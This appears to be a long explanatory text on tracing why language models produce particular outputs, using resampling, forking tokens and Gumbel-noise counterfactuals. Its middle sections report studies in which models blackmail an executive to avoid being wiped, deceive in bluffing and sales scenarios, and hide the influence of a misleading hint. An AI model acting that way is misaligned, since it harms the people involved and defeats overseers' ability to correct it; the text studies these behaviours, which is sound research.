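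*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on training methods, examines a solution with 128 line breaks that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote for a competition problem. At each break, the researchers sampled 16 continuations and counted how many reached the correct answer. They then picked the ten most promising places to branch, first by entropy and then with their own probe, which interrupts the model with "So the final answer is..." and measures how much its answer probabilities moved between one break and the next. Six of the ten places picked by entropy were in a stretch where every continuation was already correct. The places picked by the probe captured 3.6 times as much of the change in the success rate as those picked by entropy. This is a single example from the team that developed the probe, and with only 16 continuations per break, a success rate near one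 half can easily appear to jump by 25 percentage points by chance.

### Forking tokens

The direct way to check the second condition is to resample. Take the shop's assistant that offers a refund in 30 percent of runs. Suppose half of its replies open with "Unfortunately" and 5 percent of these offer a refund, while the other half open with "Thanks" and 55 percent offer one. Sampling the first word then raises or lowers the chance of a refund by 25 percentage points.

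Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this calculation to every token of a response. They started from a finished response, the base path, which they generated with greedy decoding. At each position *t* they took every alternative token *w* with a probability of at least 5 percent, put it in place of the original token and sampled 30 continuations. A second language model extracted the final answer from each continuation. This gave an outcome distribution $o_{t,w}$ for each alternative, and the distribution at the position is their weighted average:

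$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position *t*. Plotted from the first token to the last, $o_t$ shows how the chances of each final answer change as the text grows. A forking token is one at which the distribution changes abruptly, and a statistical test for sudden shifts finds them.

The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with 30 items from each of seven tasks:

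| Task | What the model had to do | Responses with a sudden shift |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice knowledge questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question by combining several facts | 32% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% |
| GSM8k | Solve school mathematics problems | 27% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
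| CoinFlip | Solve a simple yes-or-no puzzle | 0% |

With 30 items per task, each percentage could easily be off by 10 points or more. Even so, most responses in six of the seven tasks had no detectable fork, usually because one answer was highly likely from start to finish.

In one HotpotQA question, the model first had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At that token the base path continued with "Mia", and after that nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. With "Robin" in that position, the outcomes were completely different. Some outcomes also changed at tokens that look irrelevant. In a mathematics problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or continued with "by".

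The chance of drawing at least one unlikely alternative token grows with the length of a response, as does the chance of a rare token flip. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the probability that a response is completed without drawing an alternative that would greatly change the outcome distribution (a shift of about 42 percentage points when there are two possible answers). The average probability ranged from 13 to 33 percent across the seven tasks.

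The base paths in these experiments came from greedy decoding, which makes no random draws, so the experiments located only the places where a draw could have changed the outcome. To explain a randomly sampled response, an investigator would use that response as the base path and look for the token at which its outcome became likely.

### Forks that are measurement errors

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate. If half of all continuations lead to a given answer, the share in a sample of 30 has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the curve moves up and down from token to token even where the true share stays the same. With 1,000 continuations, the standard error is 1.6 points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used two 8-billion-parameter models to resample responses to 100 multiple-choice questions with 200 continuations per branch, and to two questions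 with 1,000 per branch. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes at only a few forks. The differences between repeated estimates shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as they would if sampling noise were their only cause.

The 2024 paper described GPT-3.5's behaviour as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggest. The newer results come from other models, so they don't show how much of that chaos was noise. But they make it unlikely that many of the small fluctuations in a 30-sample curve reflect real sensitivity to single words.

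*Forking Fast* also describes a method that needs fewer samples, which searches for abrupt changes and averages neighbouring positions between them. With 30 samples per branch, it is about as accurate as the raw data from three times as many. At the largest forks, though, the averaging was slightly worse than the raw data. Resampling every 16th token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks, and Bigelow and colleagues conclude that this effectively missed the forks.

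A limit on the length of continuations can also make an ordinary point in a response look like a turning point. Suppose that a problem takes 3,000 tokens to solve and the researcher allows 1,000 for each continuation. Continuations from before token 2,000 will run out of tokens and fail, and later ones will succeed, although nothing decisive happened there. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, controlled for this by also letting the model start from scratch with the same total number of tokens. Across 178 combinations of a mathematics problem and a model, only one partial solution met his criteria for a gain that restarting couldn't match. In the nine cases where he could match the token totals exactly, continuing did beat restarting, but the restarts mostly caught up when given more tokens. Bulut worked alone with two small models. His objection applies to studies of whether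 a model can solve a problem within a token limit, and much less to studies of which decision a model makes.

### Resampling whole sentences

Resampling at every token takes a lot of compute for the long texts of reasoning models. *Thought Anchors* proposed resampling by sentence instead, and found that sentences about planning and managing uncertainty most influenced the rest of the reasoning. Some of the same researchers then applied the idea to decisions in *Thought Branches*. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue there that a single reasoning text is inadequate evidence of what caused a model's answer, because the model could have written many others.

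Their main case is a test scenario Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. It reads that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally take such a sentence as the reason for the blackmail.

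The researchers tested four reasoning models (two Qwen models, a Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1) at temperature 0.7. For each, they collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, and labelled each sentence by its function. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

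$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

$A_{S_i}$ stands for the outcomes with the sentence in place, and $A'_{S_i}$ for the outcomes after the model replaces it with $T_i$. The condition keeps only the runs in which the replacement has a different meaning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. If 60 percent of runs ended in blackmail with the sentence and 40 percent without it, and all the other runs shared a single outcome, the divergence would be 0.08.

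By this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. One reason is that a model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so removing the sentence once doesn't remove the idea. The researchers therefore measured resilience, the number of rounds of regeneration before the idea stops reappearing. They regenerated the text from the target sentence onward and looked for the closest match to that sentence in the new text. If the match was similar enough, they regenerated from there and searched again. A second importance measure, counterfactual++, uses only runs in which nothing similar to the target sentence appears at that point or later.

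Statements of self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes and a blackmail rate near 50 percent, that means the rate changed by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had clearly more influence.

Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none. If the outcome occurs in 50 percent of runs, two sets of 100 runs from the same point would differ by about 0.01 on average, which is more than the reported effect. Figures as low as 0.001 suggest the researchers pooled many runs or the outcome was already nearly certain at most of these sentences.

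The result for planning sentences is partly a consequence of the measure. Counterfactual++ keeps only runs in which no blackmail plan reappears, and those runs are very unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever led them to a different outcome. The experiment also leaves the threat of deletion in the prompt in every run. It tests whether *writing* about survival changed the decision, but a model could respond to the threat without writing about it. Testing the effect of the threat itself would require a different prompt.

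### Handwritten and resampled edits

Earlier studies usually tested the influence of reasoning by inserting sentences that the researchers had written. Macar and colleagues compared such sentences with ones the model itself generated at the point of insertion. They inserted expressions of doubt, ethical concern or second thoughts into the reasoning and measured how the blackmail rate changed. Sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model in another context had almost no effect. To obtain sentences from the model at that point, the researchers generated many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

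A separate analysis rated what happened in the text immediately after each insertion, and there the advantage was smaller. In mathematics, resampled sentences were the most likely to have no effect:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
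| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

So resampled edits aren't always stronger, but they are still the right kind for locating chance, because only they are alternatives the sampler might have drawn. A handwritten sentence tests how the model reacts to text it would probably never have produced.

### Influence without a fork

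In some responses, no single sentence decides the outcome. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they selected a reasoning text that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 answers after pasting in the first sentence of that reasoning, another 100 after pasting in the first two, and so on.

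The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". The hint seems to shift many small choices, including whether the model reconsiders, since the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the hint was present. The rise alone doesn't isolate the hint's effect, because any reasoning that ends in an answer must at some point make that answer nearly certain. But because the rise was gradual, a search for a decisive draw would have found nothing in most of these texts.

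In the second study, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers used eight resumes on which its answers varied (on average, 46 percent were yes). They paired each resume with each of four names that suggested a gender and an ethnicity, and generated 500 reasoning texts for each pair. They then resampled once from every sentence and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Because the samples are spread over many texts, this method measures the average effect of a type of sentence, not the effect of one sentence in one text.

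The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed", or a close variant, raised the share of yes answers for all eight resumes, by between 1 and 7.5 percentage points. Perhaps it lowered the bar from hiring the candidate to talking to him. The smaller effects may be noise, because "The candidate is John Smith" had estimated effects ranging from −2.6 to +1.5 points even though it contains no information about suitability (the researchers had replaced all names with neutral ones).

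The study also shows why an investigator can't find the decisive sentence by picking the one that best predicts the answer. After "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no in 99 percent of cases, but the sentence had almost no effect of its own because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

Sentences that appeared more often for black women than for white men tended to help the candidate, although the correlation was weak (0.25). On average, the presence or absence of particular kinds of sentence accounted for 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions between the two groups. The reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. The names changed how likely the model was to produce particular arguments, and random sampling then determined which arguments each candidate got.

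### Sudden commitments to deceive

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used sentence-level resampling on a much larger scale, with 94.1 million continuations from four reasoning models. They built five situations in which deception is advantageous, including a card game with bluffing, the sale of a defective car and a negotiation over a job offer. They did not tell the models to deceive. The software has access to the true cards or offer, so it can determine mechanically whether an output was deceptive, without a judge.

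For each situation, the researchers kept one honest and one deceptive response to the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why only one was deceptive. They generated 50 continuations from each selected sentence and measured how many were deceptive. The rate typically stayed flat for long stretches. They recorded a "commitment juncture" wherever a single sentence raised the rate by more than 30 percentage points, roughly three standard errors.

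Between 16 percent (GPT-OSS-20B) and 58 percent (a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model) of the deceptive responses contained such a sentence, on average about 60 percent of the way through the reasoning. The outcome was still open just before these sentences, because if it had already been fixed in some way that the text didn't reveal, most continuations from that point would also have been deceptive. In the remaining responses, the rate of deceptive continuations rose in smaller steps or was high from the beginning, or the search missed the jump. To save computation, Merrill and Srivastava tested only about 15 sentences per response and chose them with a binary search, which can miss a jump if the rate rises and falls more than once.

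### What the method requires

Resampling is expensive. The GPT-3.5 study used about a million tokens, or two dollars, per response. At 100 continuations per sentence, the number used in *Thought Branches*, a reasoning text with 60 sentences needs 6,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for later analysis than for live monitoring. An investigator could afford to use it on one serious incident, but an operator could not use it on every response.

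The results also depend on the rules for deciding that two texts mean the same thing. In *Thought Branches*, a replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original sentence is below the median. A median splits the comparisons in half however similar the sentences are, so some replacements count as a change of meaning even when all of them are paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini's errors as a judge add uncertainty, particularly between similar categories such as veiled threats and explicit blackmail.

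Most importantly, the investigator must be able to make the model continue from the middle of its own response. This is simple when the model's weights are public, as they were for all four models in the blackmail study. The GPT-3.5 study used a version of the model that continued any text it received. If a closed service accepts only complete messages from a user or hides the reasoning, its customers can't locate a fork this way, although the provider can. The sampling settings must also match those used for the original response, because a fork at temperature 1 may have only one likely branch at 0.3.

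*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises resampling for replacing the text to be explained with other texts, and proposes measuring how each part of the original reasoning influenced the later parts. That method suits questions about how the parts of an argument depend on each other, but resampling is still needed to find out what else the model might have written. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning texts don't reliably indicate a model's final decision, and concludes that their content can't fully explain the effect of reasoning on honesty. The sentence where the odds change therefore may not state the reason for the change.

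### What tracing inside the network explains

*Global CoT Analysis* describes circuit tracing as an attempt to link the output of a single forward pass (the computation that produces the logits for one token) to components of the network. In the soup example, circuit tracing might identify the internal features that raise the logit of *hot* to 2.0 and that of *cold* to 1.5. This explanation would be the same whichever word the sampler drew. It would show why *cold* had a 35 percent chance, but not why this run produced *cold* and the next one *hot*, because the random number that decided the word came from outside the network.

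The same applies to internal explanations of whole decisions. Merrill and Srivastava made models less likely to commit to deception by altering small sets of attention heads (the separate units that compute attention), fewer than 10 percent of the total. This worked even in situations they hadn't used to select the heads. These heads help explain how often a model deceives, but the same heads produced both honest and deceptive responses to the same prompt.

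Tracing is most useful when combined with resampling, which identifies the tokens whose logits are worth explaining. At the fork in the actress question, researchers could use a tracing tool to look for the reason the false "Mia" ranked above the correct "Robin". That reason would explain the wrong answer if the model used greedy decoding, but with random sampling it would explain only how often the model makes this mistake.

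## What would the model have said if the prompt had been different?

Resampling shows what else a model might have written in response to the same prompt, but people who want an explanation often ask about a different prompt. A job applicant whom a model has rejected may want to know whether it would also have rejected her under another name. Her question is about one occasion, on which the sampler made particular draws. Running the model with the other name shows how it tends to respond to the new prompt, but the sampler also makes new draws, so a different result could be due to the name or to the draws.

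Researchers try to separate the two by keeping the random draws and changing only the prompt. The result is a counterfactual output, meaning what the model would or might have produced on that occasion had something been different. In the soup example, the logits of *hot*, *cold* and *green* were 2.0, 1.5 and 0, the Gumbel noise was 0.09, 1.50 and 0.37, and the sampler selected *cold*. Suppose the prompt had also mentioned a stove, raising the logit of *hot* to 3.0. With the same noise, the totals would have been 3.09, 3.00 and 0.37, so the output on that occasion would have been "hot". Repeated runs with fresh noise would instead show the model's disposition under the new prompt, which is to produce "hot" in 79 percent of runs and "cold" in 18 percent.

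### Keeping the noise and changing the text

The usual tool for such questions is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular. It lists the variables in a process and gives each one an equation that computes it from its causes and a noise term. Once the noise has a value, the equations determine everything else. Chatzi and colleagues write text generation in this form:

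$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} \circ T_i$$

Here $S_{i-1}$ is the text so far, including the prompt, $D_i$ is the distribution over next tokens, $U_i$ is the noise, and $T_i$ is the selected token. The function $f_D$ is the neural network, $f_T$ is the sampler, and the circle appends the token to the text.

To answer a counterfactual question with such a model, the investigator first infers the noise from what happened, then changes the prompt or part of the response, and finally recomputes everything that follows with the same noise. Running the new prompt in the ordinary way skips the first step and uses new noise.

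Chatzi and colleagues make the first step unnecessary by recording the noise as the model writes. In their example, the model gives its favourite colour as blue and adds, "It is the color of the sea." If a user changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new noise, it might add "Thanks for asking" and a question. A continuation with new noise might not mention the sea even if "blue" were left in place. With the original noise, the model continues after "purple" with "It is the color of lavender", which keeps the structure of the first answer.

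Reusing the seed is not enough, because the generator had already used random numbers on the opening words by the time the original run reached the word after "blue". A new run with those words pasted in would start again from the beginning of the random sequence. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the generator's internal state at every step and recreate the noise from it later. In PyTorch, a common software library, a state consists of about 16 integers, whereas storing the noise requires one number for every token in the vocabulary.

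One experiment used a short story by Llama 3 8B about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up with nothing. When her name was changed to Maeve in the first sentence and the rest was regenerated with new sampling noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it matched until the captain was about to sight the island. Maeve then wished for the return of her lost love and got a happy ending. Removing "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words.

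The example doesn't show that the name Maeve leads to happy endings. Other noise values could have given the opposite result, and only repeated runs with both names would show a tendency. The example also shows why the method works less well on longer texts. Each noise value belongs to a position in the response, so if the new version is one token longer, every later token gets noise from a different point in the sentence.

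On average, though, reusing the original sampling noise does keep texts similar. Chatzi and colleagues replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 user questions and regenerated the rest. With both models they tested, the new text was closer to the original when they reused the noise.

They also used the method to look for bias. They had two models invent census records for fictional people, then changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the later fields with the original noise. Most of the men Llama invented would have had the same or lower income had they been women, and most of the women would have had the same or higher income had they been men. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were equal, so comparing them would not have revealed this. In Ministral-8B's records, Asian Americans would have had less education had they belonged to another race.

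An investigator could also have measured the average effect by regenerating the same fields many times with new noise. The noise doesn't depend on the person's sex, so this gives the same average as reusing stored noise if the sample is large enough. Only stored noise, however, pairs each person with a single counterpart, which allows a statement about "most" of the men. That statement also depends on how the sampler turns noise into tokens.

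### Recovering the noise from a finished text

Most texts come without a record of the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, show how to infer it from the text and the model's logits. Under Gumbel-max, the selected token must have had the largest sum of logit and noise. For each token of the text, their algorithm takes three steps:

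1. It draws a total for the token that appeared, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$, where the $z_j$ are the logits.
2. It draws a total for every other token, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the first total.
3. It subtracts each token's logit from its total, which leaves the noise.

If the sampled word for the soup was "cold", the algorithm might draw totals of 3.00 for *cold*, 2.40 for *hot* and −0.30 for *green*. Subtracting the logits leaves noise of 1.50, 0.40 and −0.30. Many other noise values fit the same observation, so the answer to a counterfactual question is now a probability. If mentioning a stove raised the logit of *hot* to 3.0, about half of the noise values that fit would still give "cold", half would give "hot", and none would give "green".

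Ravfogel and colleagues used the algorithm to study changes to the model instead of changes to the prompt. Developers sometimes edit a model's weights to alter one fact, or shift its internal activity to make it more truthful, hoping everything else stays the same. Comparing fresh runs is a poor test of this because even an unaltered model generates different text each time. With the recovered noise, the unaltered model reproduces the original text exactly, so any difference in the altered model's text must come from the alteration.

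The researchers gave models the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences to complete, then computed what altered versions of the models would have written. The most precise alterations were two edits to GPT2-XL, which made it place the Louvre in Rome and the home of koalas in New Zealand. Even these edits changed the unrelated Wikipedia completions by 10 to 15 percent, measured by how much of the text would need to be changed to turn one version into the other.

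In 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, the edited model would have put the museum in Rome in only 55 percent of them. Along with the city, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and the founder changed from a Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

One changed word early in a sentence can alter all the words after it, so these figures are not counts of separate side effects. They also depend on the assumption that the models selected tokens by Gumbel-max.

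### One distribution, several answers

A small example shows how much the answer depends on that assumption. Suppose a model samples from tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and produces B. With a different prompt, the probabilities would have been 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Which token would the model have produced with that prompt?

| Assumption about the draw | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
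| Inverse transform, order A, B, C | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Inverse transform, order C, A, B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| Fresh draw | 20% | 30% | 50% |

With inverse-transform sampling in the order A, B, C, token B covers the numbers from 0.5 to 0.8, so the random number that produced B was in that range. With the other prompt, C covers everything above 0.5, so the output would have been C. In the order C, A, B, token B covers 0.7 to 1 with either prompt, so the output would have stayed B.

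In Gumbel-max sampling, the tokens are again like visitors racing to a poster, with their probabilities as arrival rates. If the prompt changes but the noise stays the same, B arrives when it did before. A takes 2.5 times as long as before, so it still loses to B. C takes 40 percent of its original time, so it now beats B if its original time was less than 2.5 times B's.

Suppose that B arrived at time *t*. C overtakes it if C's further wait after *t* was shorter than 1.5*t*. This wait is random with a rate of 0.2, and *t* itself is random with a rate of 1, the sum of the three probabilities. Averaging over *t* gives

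$$P(\text{C}) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + 0.2 \times 1.5} = \frac{3}{13} \approx 23\%$$

and B keeps the remaining 10/13.

Test runs cannot show which row of the table is right, however many are made. In 100 requests, the first prompt gives A 50 times, B 30 times and C 20 times, and the second gives 20, 30 and 50. With the order A, B, C, the second prompt would have turned 30 of the A's into B's and all 30 B's into C's. With the order C, A, B, it would have turned 30 of the A's into C's and left the B's unchanged. Both orders give the same totals. Statisticians call a quantity that cannot be determined from the observed data non-identifiable, and both Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

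Both groups justify Gumbel-max partly by a property called counterfactual stability. Under this property, a new prompt can replace the sampled token with another only if it multiplies the other token's probability by a larger factor than the sampled token's. Suppose a model sampled A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4. If the new prompt raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the output must remain A. Gumbel-max always meets this condition when it samples from the full distribution, but top-k or top-p sampling can violate it.

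Stability narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. In the three-token example, it rules out A, whose probability fell, but allows both B and C. The first three rows of the table all satisfy stability.

With only two possible outcomes, stability does give a single answer. Suppose that the model rejects the applicant in 60 out of 100 runs under her own name and in 40 out of 100 under another name. At least 20 of the 60 rejections would then have been acceptances under the other name, and possibly all 60. Given her rejection, the probability that the other name would have led to an acceptance is therefore between one third and one. Under stability, that probability is one third, the lowest possible value, because stability preserves as many of the original outcomes as it can. With a fresh run, it is 60 percent. A tribunal that asked whether the name had probably made the difference would get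 a no from stability and a yes from a fresh run.

### The case for a fresh run

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for the last row of the table. A language model with a positive temperature is meant to be a truly random process, in which nothing beyond the probabilities determines the next token. On this view, a run with one prompt gives no information about how a draw would have gone after another prompt. Beckers proves that, in a causal model of this kind, the counterfactual outputs have exactly the distribution that the language model ordinarily gives for the new prompt. The proof relies on every token depending on the whole prompt, so that a different prompt changes the conditions of every draw.

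Beckers concedes that computers only imitate randomness, and he considers what would follow from taking their workings literally. If a system used the time of day as its seed, and someone ran a prompt on a Tuesday, the most likely output for a second prompt could be completely different depending on whether it was run that Tuesday or on a Wednesday. The day has nothing to do with the question, and an answer that depends on it is useful only for one implementation. He points out that computer scientists normally interpret programs that use random numbers by treating the probabilities as basic and ignoring how the machine produces them.

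In his view, the Gumbel approach is not ideal, because it depends on the details of a sampler, and not literal, because it replaces the system's actual sampler with a more convenient one. He regards stability as an optional bias towards outputs that resemble the original. If 1,000 answers are equally likely with both prompts, stability guarantees that the model would have given the same answer, while a fresh run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating it.

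One common way to explain an output is to find a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different one. The method's bias towards similar outputs makes such changes harder to find.

According to Beckers, stability doesn't require Gumbel noise. Researchers can instead take the ordinary distribution for the new prompt, exclude the tokens that stability rules out, and rescale the rest. With A excluded in the example above, this gives B 37.5 percent and C 62.5 percent. Gumbel-max gives B a much higher probability, so stability alone can't justify its figures. In an example Beckers borrows from other researchers, the token that appeared becomes impossible, and the other two have new probabilities of 40 and 60 percent. Gumbel-max changes these to 35 and 65, and he finds nothing in the observation to support the shift.

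### The case for keeping the noise

The strongest reply starts from everyday reasoning about chance. Someone who bets on tails when the coin lands on heads will say she would have won by betting on heads. She assumes the coin would have landed the same way, because her bet had no influence on it. Beckers's own rules support her, since they keep every variable at its actual value if the change doesn't affect its causes. He reaches a different result for language models because he leaves the random numbers out of the causal model. On a real computer they are a separate variable, and the generator produces them without using the prompt.

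vLLM and many other engines already sample with Gumbel-max, so the Gumbel approach does not always replace the real sampler. If a request to such an engine had its own seed, recomputing with the same noise shows what that software would have done with another prompt, apart from rounding. For a program that uses the inverse transform, the inverse transform with that program's token order is the better choice for the same reason.

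In vLLM, however, requests without a seed share a stream of random numbers, and for these the literal approach gives the same answer as Beckers's. A different prompt could have arrived a moment later or produced a longer response, and either could have changed which random numbers it received. Nobody can reconstruct which numbers those would have been, so a fresh draw is the best available description of what would have happened.

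Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise even where the real sampler is unknown. They use psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, in which a person gives each option a fixed value plus random noise and picks the highest total. If there are more than two options, their noise is independent and identically distributed, and the choice probabilities follow a softmax, then the noise must be Gumbel. The answer then no longer depends on an arbitrary order of tokens. But this result only helps if the software selects tokens in this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe that assumption as an appeal to precedent.

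Beckers's filtering has its own weakness. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, require that counterfactual answers, averaged over all the occasions that might have occurred, match the model's ordinary behaviour with the new prompt. Beckers's filtering fails this test in the three-token example. A could not replace B or C, so it could appear only on the 50 occasions in 100 that originally gave A. Stability excludes nothing on those occasions, so A has its ordinary probability of 20 percent and would appear 10 times in 100, whereas the model gives A 20 times with the second prompt.

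Both Gumbel-max and unfiltered fresh runs pass the test. Shifts like the one from 40 to 35 percent help Gumbel-max produce the correct totals. Other stable mechanisms with different shifts would also pass, so Beckers is still correct that the exact figures are a matter of choice.

### From tokens to meanings

Keeping the same sampling noise preserves the choice of token, which is a problem when that token means different things in two situations. In an example from Pona and colleagues, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and selects option 2, which is to hide. In another scene a lion approaches, and option 2 is to face it. Noise that made the token "2" more likely in the first scene also makes it more likely in the second, so the method predicts that the model will act recklessly even though it was cautious in the first scene.

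The alternative adds a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious or brave. It infers the noise behind the meaning, works out which meaning the model would have chosen in the new situation, and then selects an action with that meaning. In the lion scene, this makes the cautious options more likely, whatever their numbers. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works even with services that don't provide logits, but taking many samples is expensive.

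In one test, the researchers altered GPT2-XL so that biographies of men became biographies of women. They compared their method with recovered token noise on 250 texts. With token noise, the most probable profession changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for their method. In a second test, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from Reddit and checked the main emotion of the continuation:

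| Model and source of the categories | Changed with token noise | Changed with the meaning-based method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, emotions labelled by people | 32% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emotions labelled by people | 37% | 5% |
| GPT2-XL, categories found by a language model | 54% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, categories found by a language model | 67% | 41% |

These results confirm that the method works as intended, but they aren't evidence that the model would have kept the profession or the emotion. The method is designed to favour the original meaning, and it scores higher on the test for doing so. If making a biography female also tends to turn an engineer into a nurse, that tendency is a fact about the altered model. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to expose such side effects, but Pona and colleagues remove them from the result.

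The identification problem also remains, so researchers must still assume how chance selects a meaning. They must also decide which meanings to distinguish. Very broad categories hide important differences, while the method comes close to working with individual words again if the categories are very narrow.

### Rewriting student essays

The preference for similar outputs that Beckers criticises can be useful when similarity is the goal. *Gumbel Machine* shows students an improved version of their own writing. The system infers noise from the student's text, changes the prompt to request a higher score on one criterion, and generates a new version with the inferred noise. A multiplier on the noise controls how closely the new version follows the original.

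The student wrote the text without a sampler, so there is no real sampling noise to recover. The noise that the system infers reflects how the student's words differ from those the model would have favoured. The paper therefore describes Gumbel-max as a modelling choice and doesn't claim to show what the student would have written.

Its experiments reveal what the noise contributes. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to write at a requested score, and then generated texts with and without the recovered noise. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the second measure is the agreement between the requested score and the score that an automated grader gave, with 1 as perfect agreement:

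| Student texts | Similarity, without noise | Similarity, with noise | Score agreement, without noise | Score agreement, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of short passages | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Essays | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

For summaries, the noise made the new version slightly more similar to the original, with almost no downside. For essays, it increased similarity more, but the texts matched the requested scores much less closely.

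Four people with teaching experience also compared the system's summaries with those of a model simply told to edit as little as possible. In 200 comparisons, they found the system's version more similar to the student's text 64 times and less similar 39 times, and saw no difference in the other 97. They didn't find its versions significantly more useful overall.

### Choosing a method

For most explanations, fresh runs are the right choice. They show how a change to the prompt affects what the model tends to output, they work with any service, and they require no assumption about the sampler. They are also better for searching for a small change that would have led to a very different output, because their results aren't biased towards the original output.

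Shared noise helps measure a small difference with few samples, a use that Beckers also accepts. Suppose a shop's assistant answers a refund request with a single token, yes or no, and says yes in 30 percent of runs with one prompt and 25 percent with another. If the runs are independent, most of the variation in the comparison comes from the random draws. If each pair of runs shares its Gumbel noise, only 5 pairs in 100 give different answers, and the change of prompt causes each of those differences. The same precision then requires only about an eighth as many pairs. The advantage shrinks for long answers because the two texts diverge. Recovered noise similarly helps when studying edits to a model, because it removes the ordinary variation that can hide small side effects.

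To find out what a particular run would have produced, an investigator needs a record of its random numbers and a description of the sampler the system used. Gumbel noise is correct only if that sampler was Gumbel-max. The meaning-based method suits simulations in which a character's choices should stay consistent across scenes, but it is a poor test of whether changing the prompt or the model affects those choices.

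The rejected applicant will rarely have access to such a record. Without further assumptions, she can establish only how often the model rejects her under each name, and the range those rates imply for the probability that the name decided her case. If the model rejects her in 60 percent of runs under her own name and 40 percent under the other, she can show that the name affects the model's decisions and that this probability is at least one third.

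## How can a disposition be told apart from an accident?

The rejected applicant's argument depended on two rates, which she could learn only by running the model many times. Finding out whether any output is typical of a model also takes many runs. A disposition is the rate at which a model produces a kind of output with a given prompt and settings, while an accident is an output that is rare under the conditions that produced it. There is no natural boundary between the two, and how low a rate must be to dismiss an output depends on the stakes. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is negligible for a clumsy sentence but alarming for a leaked password.

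### What a number of runs can establish

Suppose a shop's chatbot insults a customer and the transcript is the only evidence. If the model produced insults in 1 percent of runs with that prompt, a single run would have a 1 percent chance of containing one. Statisticians usually reject a candidate rate if, at that rate, either a count at least as high as the observed one or a count at least as low would have a probability below 2.5 percent. The rates they don't reject form a two-sided 95 percent confidence interval. Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the actual probability of each count instead of an approximation.

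If a model produces an insult in a single run, the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate of insults on that prompt is 2.5 to 100 percent. The transcript proves that the model can produce an insult with this prompt, but the model might do so every time or only about once in thirty runs.
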